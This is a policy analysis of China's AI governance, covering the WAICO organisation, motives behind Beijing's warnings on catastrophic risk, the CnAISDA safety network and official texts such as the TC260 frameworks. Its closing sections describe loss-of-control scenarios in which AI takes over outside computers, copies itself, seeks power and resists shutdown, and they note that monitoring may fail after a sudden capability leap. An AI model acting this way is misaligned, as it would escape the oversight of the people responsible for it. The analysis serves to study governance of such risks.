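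The plan's tenth point is devoted to safety. It proposes risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems, shared information about threats, emergency response and more research on making AI interpretable. These measures would all help against catastrophic risk, but the plan doesn't mention loss of control. The specific problems it names are more ordinary ones, such as misuse, biased algorithms and poor protection of personal data.

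### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Beijing was still inviting all parties to take part. On 16 July, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of the other founders signed the agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters.

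The agreement creates WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is meant to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes.

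CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) gave the fullest account of what WAICO will do. The agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but neither the broadcaster nor the ministry gave the voting rules, the members' dues or a budget. CCTV described three areas of work:

- Helping developing countries to obtain AI technology and skills, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy. This is the priority.
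- Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, adapting AI Plus to each country's conditions, and building open-source communities together.
- Supporting the UN's role in AI governance, its development goals and its Global Digital Compact of 2024.

None of the three deals with severe risk, and Ma's guidelines are not among them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, does list safety among the organisation's general aims, after wider cooperation and better access to AI. CCTV also reported that joining would not impose "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development. That wording allows necessary restrictions, but none of these accounts describes an office within WAICO that could impose them.

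An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, draws on China's 2025 proposal and the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency to outline a stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The WAICO that China founded is closer to a development agency combined with a discussion forum.

### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed in July. Vaid lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 12 Asian and 10 African countries, which makes 28, so China is presumably the twenty-ninth. The Asian founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the African founders include Ethiopia and Cameroon. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes all 29 as Global South countries, though the term doesn't usually include Russia, Belarus or Serbia.

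Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) reprinted. China was the first country to ratify it. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the organisation was still in preparation and would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

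No Western or strongly Western-aligned country is a founder of WAICO, and India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, expects none to join. Membership is open, so a government can decline by not signing, without giving a reason. The United States coordinates AI supply chains with its partners through its own grouping, Pax Silica. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

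India has signed up to Pax Silica, along with Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and the Philippines. Kapoor and Saad, two commentators writing from India, expect many developing countries with little AI capacity to turn to China. They think the choice is harder for India, which has not yet built a sovereign AI capability and is wary of depending on anyone else's.

### What China has promised and what has arrived

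Xi's speech contained the most specific pledges so far. Over the next five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. It will also develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

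The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight per country if about 130 developing countries share them equally. MAZU may do more good, since a storm warning can save lives even where few people own a computer. Xi gave no figure for computing power. Caixin Global reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the same event for more computing power and wider access to advanced models.

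Open-weight models, by contrast, are already available. Ng and Chan write that many people across the developing world find Chinese models such as DeepSeek's appealing and often cheaper than American ones, but they give no figures for how widely the models are used. Downloads would be a poor measure, because one copy might serve a whole ministry while another might sit unused. In Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open-source work as valuable for the world.

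A free model still needs expensive hardware to run. During the conference, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it said has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, and a user would need about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Most schools and clinics would have to use a smaller model or rent K3 from a company that runs it. Renting would bring back the dependence on a supplier that open weights are supposed to remove.

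### Why alarm could cost Beijing support

Beijing has told these countries that the great danger for them is being left out. A pause in training frontier AI, or a licensing system for it, could look like a way of leaving them out, because the countries with leading laboratories would stop while they were ahead and everyone else would need permission to catch up. Washington already defends its export controls on security grounds. Xi asked other countries in his Shanghai speech to oppose "overstretching" national security, Beijing's phrase for using security as a pretext to restrict another country's technology. If Chinese leaders also said that frontier AI might kill everyone, they would give Washington a better argument for the restrictions they want these governments to reject.

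Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the more dangerous Beijing says frontier AI is, the harder it becomes to justify giving it away. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China mentions speculation that Chinese companies will soon have to stop publishing their best models because of the risks and the cost of training. She takes Xi's support for open source as a sign that China isn't ready to give it up. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models, but finds it unclear whether the motive is concern about the models' behaviour or about know-how leaking abroad.

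So Beijing has a motive to play down catastrophic risk when it addresses developing countries. The strength of that motive depends on how much these countries dislike restrictions, and their statements on that are mixed.

Governments across the Global South increasingly see AI as a tool for growth and better public services, and less as an abstract frontier technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment article *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026). In Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office of WAICO and asked for rules covering everything from semiconductors to ethics. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted AI to help fight online scams and human trafficking. The risks these leaders had in mind were mostly ones their citizens already face.

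Ethiopia's innovation ministry presented the country's WAICO membership as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. It also highlighted WAICO's aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The phrase comes from the agreement itself, so we can infer little from it about what Ethiopia would want done about a dangerous model.

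*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the foreign leaders said AI may be humanity's greatest development opportunity but also poses potential risks. The rest of its summary of their remarks is praise for China, and a host's account is weak evidence of such praise. The mention of risk is more interesting, because the ministry could easily have left it out.

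No leader in these accounts calls for a pause or rejects one. The closest to a rejection came in Guangxi in September, when ministers from Southeast Asia agreed with their Chinese hosts that AI's risks are no reason to give up developing it. But proposals to slow down are mostly aimed at a few companies in the United States and China, and hardly anyone is asking Cambodia or Laos to give up AI.

Some people also cite inequality as a reason to slow AI development. In an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, described a discussion at which delegates from the Global South had expressed great anxiety. He said some African countries were still building power grids and internet connections, yet already felt pressure to join an AI race they could not afford. Many feared a new kind of technological dependence.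 Miailhe concluded that the race must slow down, without stopping, to allow time to work out how to share the gains, and that this would require an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same countries directly, and its title contradicts the idea that only rich countries need to worry about frontier risk.

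Fraud detection, weather warnings and better public services can run on existing models, so poorer countries would keep them if training of larger models stopped. They would lose future improvements, but the halt might also give them time to catch up. A ban on publishing powerful models would hurt them much more, since they can't train their own. China's partners therefore have good reason to oppose strict limits on open-weight models, and much less reason to oppose a pause in frontier training that also bound the United States and China.

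Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks that the pursuit of foreign users may push China to say more about risk. As Chinese models approach the frontier, she argues in DigiChina, the country's leaders have more reason to show that they share international concerns, especially in markets that matter for global competition. Xi's speech fits this view, because he mentioned loss of control in front of the governments he was courting. Their presence may still have discouraged him from proposing remedies that would limit access, and the speech contains no call for a pause or for international licences.

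### Market share, influence and the recipients' gain

Critics say that China's generosity is a way to win customers and allies. Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for China to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software that AI applications run on. She regards WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto that stack. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, argues that as Washington withdraws from setting norms for cyberspace and AI, Beijing hopes to win support for its own state-centred approach.

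Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would keep its promises of diversity where they clashed with its politics. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. She suspects Beijing would hardly support that. Chinese models can also retain the effects of their political training when used abroad, as Alex Colville's question in English about Uyghur culture showed, although users can retrain open-weight models to remove those effects.

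The counterargument is that recipients can gain whatever China's motives are. A contributor to Asia Times argues that countries used to following other people's AI rules should accept an invitation to help write them, even one that serves Beijing's interests. Costigan accepts that the offer is probably persuasive in countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. Rivalry between China and the United States can also help recipients, because a government can bargain with two suppliers competing for its business. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's representatives, issued a statement supporting pro-innovation policy and workforce training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the start of a better American offer.

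How well the reply works depends on what China supplies. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, but it can lose a rented Chinese cloud service or the Chinese engineers who run its data centre. Chinese officials cite the same danger of being cut off when they argue for self-reliance at home, and a Kenyan or Indonesian official could apply their reasoning to China.

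Schaefer considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, which have not been very successful. She will believe WAICO is gaining real traction when a broader range of countries joins.

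## Three readings of China's warnings about AI

Chinese officials have strong reasons to promote AI at home and abroad, yet they keep warning about it. In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, lists the remark first in its collection of such statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

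Analysts explain the warnings in three ways. Some believe that Chinese leaders have come to share their scientists' fear of catastrophe. Others believe that the warnings mainly serve political control and diplomacy. A third group accepts that the fear is real but thinks officials can express it only if doing so doesn't slow development. These camps overlap, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has supplied some of the best evidence for both the fear and the limits on it.

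### The concern is real and growing

The case for genuine concern starts with several of China's most senior AI researchers, who have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. These scientists also have influence with the government. Sheehan points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that academics fill the advisory bodies in China, whereas company executives dominate the American debate on AI policy. Over several years, the scientists' phrases have appeared in increasingly authoritative official texts, which suggests that their worries have reached the leadership too.

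Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, has written since 2015 about machines that surpass people. In an article that year he described a "superbrain" that could improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that it might be a devil rather than an angel. In 2021 Huang, Gao Wen (who had lectured the Politburo on AI three years earlier) and five colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. They described an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human ability, and wrote that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In 2023 Huang signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

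Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, worries more about the present. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are unpredictable. He also considered fraud with faked voices and faces already a serious risk, but at the time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

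Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which capability and safety should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Zhou has put resources behind the idea, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have given the starkest warnings. Yao, a Tsinghua professor and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity had found a way to create a far more powerful new species. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Yao has standing with China's leadership, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter.

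Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In his *People's Daily* interview of January 2026, he also said that current safety methods may fail. He expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, to be ineffective with a superintelligence. He would like such a system to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, according to the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

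Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a good reason to doubt foreigners' occasional suspicion that Chinese scientists issue these warnings for a foreign audience. The article covers Huang, Zhou and Zhang, who made most of their statements in Chinese, many of them in speeches to audiences in China, and nobody promoted those speeches abroad. Its author allows that some experts may speak up to look far-sighted.

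The same author finds much of the reasoning vague. In the 2021 paper, for instance, Huang and his colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, and a paragraph later call the method extremely difficult. Huang's academy has also produced little safety research. The people giving these warnings may still be afraid, but their weak arguments raise doubts about how well anyone has briefed the leadership.

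### From scientists to Party documents

Foreign contacts helped make the subject respectable in China. In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yao also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI developers, and the chief executive of the Chinese start-up Zhipu signed the proposal along with the scientists.

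Official language changed over the same period. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue, called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi repeated the call in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In July 2024 the Third Plenum asked for a system to supervise AI *anquan*.

Sheehan bases his most careful argument on where the drafters put that request. It appears in a subsection on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered elsewhere. He concludes that the Party leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship. He admits that later explanations were less clear. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

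Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* makes a similar argument about the Politburo session of April 2025. The plenum had asked only for oversight in general. At the session, Xi asked for monitoring and early warning, which Concordia AI counts among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese text up to then. But it also notes that the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public.

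Writers on national security took up the subject in the same months. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in a Party-run journal that existential risk from AI belonged on the national security agenda. In April the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* that new technologies must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of concern about loss of control. That inference is shaky because, as Sheehan notes, senior leaders had used the same slogan for years, apparently to mean national security and China's control over the technology.

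The audience for a warning is another clue, because officials have less reason to pose when they address their own bureaucracy. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was meant mainly for domestic use. The committee released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Within four months of its release, version 1.0 had also led to a draft plan for technical standards.

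The concern has continued to gain institutional support. In early 2026 standards officials set up a working group on AI safety and put Zhou Bowen in charge of it. Sheehan described the group in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026. He said that AI safety had risen much higher on the leadership's agenda, but that the leadership had not made up its mind. People involved in version 2.0 had told him much the same about themselves. After Anthropic's Mythos arrived, some of Sheehan's contacts found Chinese officials relaxed about it, seeing it as one more cybersecurity problem, while others found them shaken.

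### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists' most visible achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched in Paris in February 2025 during an international AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese news reports and Party documents.

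The model for a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared in the name of a national institute that did not yet exist. In a speech at the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a Chinese network for research on AI development and safety.

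Singer and colleagues single out four people. Yao brought scientific prestige, and Xue brought access to the State Council, which he advises. Zeng had served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in a Hong Kong newspaper and called it China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, though the association's website did not mention her.

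CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, not a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the laboratories that Huang and Zhou lead, and research centres under the industry ministry. With a network, the government did not have to choose a winner among the competing groups. A new agency would have needed agreement among several parts of the state that all wanted to lead on AI governance, as Sheehan had predicted in 2024. Canada, France and India had already chosen networks. China's network also left the Party free to decide later how strictly to test Chinese models.

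A network was also cheap. Britain's institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, while Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had any staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website seemed to exist only in English. CnAISDA represented China abroad and advised the government, but it didn't test models.

The founders put "development" in the name because they needed to be acceptable at home as well as credible abroad. Chinese AI rules since 2023 had called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, and a body devoted to safety alone would have seemed at odds with them. The English name, for readers abroad, puts "safety" first, while the Chinese name puts "development" first. One member, an industrial research centre called CCID, had little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have joined to represent industry.

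CnAISDA is good evidence that the scientists are worried. At its launch, they circulated a proposal for early warning of AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The association is much weaker evidence that China's leaders are worried. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

The association has since become more prominent inside China. In July 2025 it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society attended the 2026 conference and writes in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that he saw a maturing network whose members divide the work. Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test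 for. But Triolo saw little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could legally demand to examine a company's model before release.

### The warnings serve political control and diplomacy

Sceptics start from the rules that Chinese companies have to follow, which mostly concern what a chatbot may say. If *anquan* means political control in those rules, it probably means much the same when officials talk about AI *anquan* elsewhere. Foreigners who hear a warning about rogue machines may be hearing what they hope for. Beijing has no reason to correct them, since the misunderstanding makes China look responsible and does it no harm.

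Alex Colville of the China Media Project makes the fullest case. He argues against Sheehan and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans. Besides the 31 official risks, Colville cites sample test questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write. In these, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and negative opinion of China abroad counts as a possible risk to national security. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model generated a response to Colville's team denying that Taiwan had any "democratization process".

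Some writers on AI safety count it as a catastrophe if AI helps authoritarian governments shape what their people know and think. Colville also argues that, by that standard, China's *anquan* tests add to catastrophic risk.

Alvin Graylin, also of the Asia Society, attended the same 2026 conference as Triolo but formed a different impression. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin mostly regulators and developers. Even the institutes mix the two meanings of *anquan*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reports that one think tank under the industry ministry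 assesses the "safety" of models by looking for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality".

Chinese officials have given their most vivid warnings to international audiences, which suggests that the warnings are partly diplomatic. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity needed a stop button. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI presents these remarks as signs that Beijing wants to cooperate, but a government that only wanted to look more responsible than its rival could also have made them.

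Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, described this calculation to ChinaTalk. When American officials first proposed to discuss AI safety, he said, Beijing gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. It agreed after realising that the world expected leadership from the two strongest AI powers and that the subject had little downside for China. Sheehan likewise conceded in 2024 that China might have signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on frontier AI from a British summit, simply to stay part of the international discussion. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

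These arguments explain a good deal, but not everything. Colville shows what the binding rules cover, but not what the Third Plenum meant when it listed AI beside biosecurity and disaster relief. In an interview with Colville, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Sheehan agreed that the Party had mostly used "safety" to mean ideological and political security, and said that it had recently begun to use the word for large-scale accidents as well. Diplomacy can't explain technical warnings in Chinese that few foreigners will read.

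The desire for political control and the fear of catastrophe may even support each other. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government that polices what chatbots say about Taiwan therefore has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

### How many people in China study catastrophic risk?

Some sceptics argue that hardly anyone in China works on catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 an observer could still describe the field as one small organisation that recruited newcomers and a few people who repeated Western ideas. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said in May 2026 that talk of existential risk had spread far less in China than in Berkeley.

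The available counts suggest that China's AI safety research field was small but real by 2024. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year, or about 90 in all. Eleven key research groups wrote a substantial share of them. The subjects included ways to make a model forget what it has learned, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for signs that a model seeks power.

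These figures are more than two years old, and Concordia AI works to promote the field whose papers it counted. The number of papers also doesn't measure their quality. Sheehan noted at the time that university groups did much of the research, while China's leading AI companies published relatively little.

Students at the best universities were not especially alarmed either. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024) covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, 80% of whom agreed that AI would do more good than harm. A person can believe that and still fear a small chance of disaster, so the result shows optimism about AI more clearly than indifference to its risks.

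A small field can still have influence when a few of its members advise the government, as Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou do, so the counts are a poor guide to how worried China's leaders are. They better reflect how much expert help would be available if those leaders decided to test every advanced model seriously.

### The concern is real but capped

A third reading is that officials are allowed to name the danger as long as nothing in their warnings slows development. Unlike the first two readings, this one is consistent with both the content of the warnings and the policies leaders have proposed. The warnings have become more technical in documents for Chinese engineers, which would be unlikely if they were only for show. Leaders have also proposed nothing that slowed AI down, as they probably would have if they were thoroughly alarmed.

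On this account, leaders accept that AI could go badly wrong, but they also need it for growth. Gong Ke's remark that not developing is the greatest insecurity echoes an old Party saying that Sheehan often hears from Chinese policy advisers. Testing, monitoring and emergency plans address the fear without slowing growth much. A pause would slow growth far more and might leave China further behind the United States. An official drafting a warning can therefore describe the danger at length, but has good reason to recommend only measures that have little effect on growth.

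Sheehan and Singer come closest to this view. They write that China gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both words and practice, and hopes that standards and tests will let it avoid burdensome regulation. In version 2.0 of the framework, for example, TC260 warned that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, it proposed better assessing how flaws spread from a published model to others built on it, which would not stop criminals or delay a model's release.

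Some Chinese experts say openly how they rank the danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control. The think tank still gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

Huang Tiejun now sounds much like the officials. In 2025, two years after he signed the call for a pause, an interviewer asked him whether safety and progress were in conflict. Huang replied that nobody should dull a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. According to Logogram, he gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the pause. He may hold both views, or he may find one easier to express in public.

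Zeng Yi's interview is the best evidence against a cap. Zeng advised humanity to "slow down a bit" in the Party's newspaper, so any cap can't be absolute. But he is a scholar, he was talking about superintelligence, not AI in general, and he proposed no measure against any Chinese company. When China Daily ran excerpts in English, the editors added that the views were not necessarily the paper's. If there is a cap, it seems to restrict what officials propose more than what scholars may say.

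The cap may also be temporary. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Beijing tends to handle a new technology in three stages, which he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, officials first brought online speech under control, then spread the technology through the economy with Internet Plus. They dealt with its wider effects only later, through data protection laws and a crackdown on the big platforms. With AI, they concentrated on content from 2021 to 2023 and then moved on to AI Plus. Sheehan thinks the governing stage is just beginning, with rules from April 2026 on chatbots that imitate people.

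Gewirtz also expects a wider crackdown on AI companies at some point, and thinks international competition has helped delay it. If this is right, Beijing has postponed strict control of AI rather than rejected it. The internet may be a misleading precedent, though, because a government can rein in a badly run platform after the damage is done but could not rein in AI after permanently losing control of it.

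### Why officials might hold back

One account of the cap, the stigma explanation, is that officials limit their warnings because alarm would discredit AI development itself. Frightening language from Beijing might put off investors, local governments and ordinary users, and might help Washington justify its restrictions.

Other explanations for the cap do not involve AI's reputation. Leaders may think a slowdown would cost too much or that loss of control is too remote to spend money on now, or they may still be undecided. Sheehan and Singer, for instance, attribute the preference for development to China's hope that AI will help with falling prices and an ageing population.

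The differences should show in what officials say. If they care only about cost, they can use the most frightening language as long as the remedies are cheap. If they fear stigma, they should avoid such language even when no remedy follows. If they think the danger is remote, their warnings should become stronger as evidence of it grows. If they are undecided, different offices should contradict each other.

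### What each reading predicts

Much of the evidence fits more than one reading. For example, signing a declaration that imposes no obligations fits all three. The most revealing evidence would be a binding rule that delayed a Chinese model because of catastrophic risk, at real cost to its developer. The case would also have to involve neither forbidden opinions nor foreign suppliers. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are only for control and diplomacy, or with the belief in a firm cap.

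| Evidence | If the concern is real and growing | If the warnings serve control and diplomacy | If the concern is real but capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of official texts | Warnings become more specific, reach higher-ranking texts and begin to include slowing or stopping as remedies | Loss of control stays vague and mixed with censorship, and the strongest language is for foreigners | Dangers become more specific, but the remedies remain testing, monitoring and emergency plans |
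| Reaction to foreign warnings | Officials discuss the evidence, even when it comes from a rival | Officials welcome warnings that improve China's image and attack those that harm it | Officials agree that the danger exists and reject calls to slow down |
| Rules on developers | Regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities and can delay a release | Binding rules cover content and public order, and catastrophic risk appears only in guidance | Companies must test, report and plan for emergencies, but these duties rarely delay a release |
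| International signatures | China accepts limits that others can check, even at some cost to its own developers | China signs texts that bring prestige or a seat at the table and impose no duties | China signs statements on human control and shared testing, but declines limits on training or release |

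## What the official warnings say and what they leave out

Official warnings that AI might escape human control began in September 2024 with the first framework from TC260, the standards committee under the internet regulator. The starkest came in *Qiushi* in November 2026. In between, Xi, the state security minister and TC260 produced five more texts about AI's dangers. Over those 26 months, the warnings became more specific and began to describe the dangers as present rather than future, but the remedies they proposed hardly changed.

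### Framework 1.0, September 2024

TC260 wrote that it could not rule out (不排除) future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, according to Reuters' paraphrase in The Straits Times. Such an AI might then compete with humans for control.

Engineers could look for most of these steps. A program that takes over someone else's computers no longer depends on the machines its owner can switch off. If it has also copied itself, deleting the original does little to stop it, and with passwords or money it could keep people from interfering. Self-awareness is the exception, because there is no agreed test for an inner life and a program could take all the other steps without one.

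The committee makes almost no claim about likelihood when it writes "cannot rule out," and the word "future" limits its warning to AI beyond anything Chinese companies were selling at the time.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, compared the three frameworks in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that version 1.0 concentrated on flaws inside AI systems and on dangers in using them. Version 1.0 therefore put the scenario of a contest between humans and machines in the same class as more everyday problems.

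The remedies follow a pattern TC260 has kept ever since, which Xinhua gives as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". The committee sorts the risks, proposes technical fixes, and adds management measures for companies and officials. The stated purpose, in the English text from SESEC, is to promote consensus and coordinated efforts among governments, companies, researchers and others. This approach works well for a leaking database, but nobody yet knows what the technical response to an AI that seeks power should be.

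### The Politburo session, April 2025

Seven months later Xi himself told the Politburo that AI brings an "unprecedented opportunity for development" and "unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战, literally risks and challenges "never encountered before").

Xi's April 2025 warning contained no "may" or "might", but it hardly needed one because he named no particular danger. His sentence could apply to unemployment, faked videos or a foreign chip embargo as well as to rogue machines. TC260 had already been more specific, and Xi's warning was new only because of his rank.

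CSET's translation gives the session's official topic as strengthening the development and supervision of AI, but Xinhua's headline left out supervision. In the body, Xi first told officials to "win superiority" in AI, master high-end chips and build foundational hardware and software that is "autonomously controllable" (自主可控). He called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable only later. Both passages use the same Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*. The first use means that China must control its technology so that foreign suppliers can't cut China off. The second presumably means that people should control the technology itself, but an official who had just heard the first could easily take both to be about supply.

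Xi asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This approach, much like how governments prepare for floods, suits dangers that build up visibly and leave people able to act, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud or an attack on a power station. But a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to respond, so monitoring and warning would have to work the first time. Later official texts repeat Xi's proposals without addressing this problem.

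### Framework 2.0, September 2025

TC260 made its scenario more specific in the second version, writing that AI might go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. If abilities grow gradually, last month's test is still a fair guide to this month's model, but after a leap that test may be worthless, and the people responsible may learn of the change only from what the model does.

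The committee also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). This was a more important change than adding a risk to a list of dozens, because a principle is supposed to guide the whole document. An expert writing on the regulator's website went further than TC260, whose own scenario ended with AI seeking power. The expert explained the principle as a guard against threats to human survival and development, and raised the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

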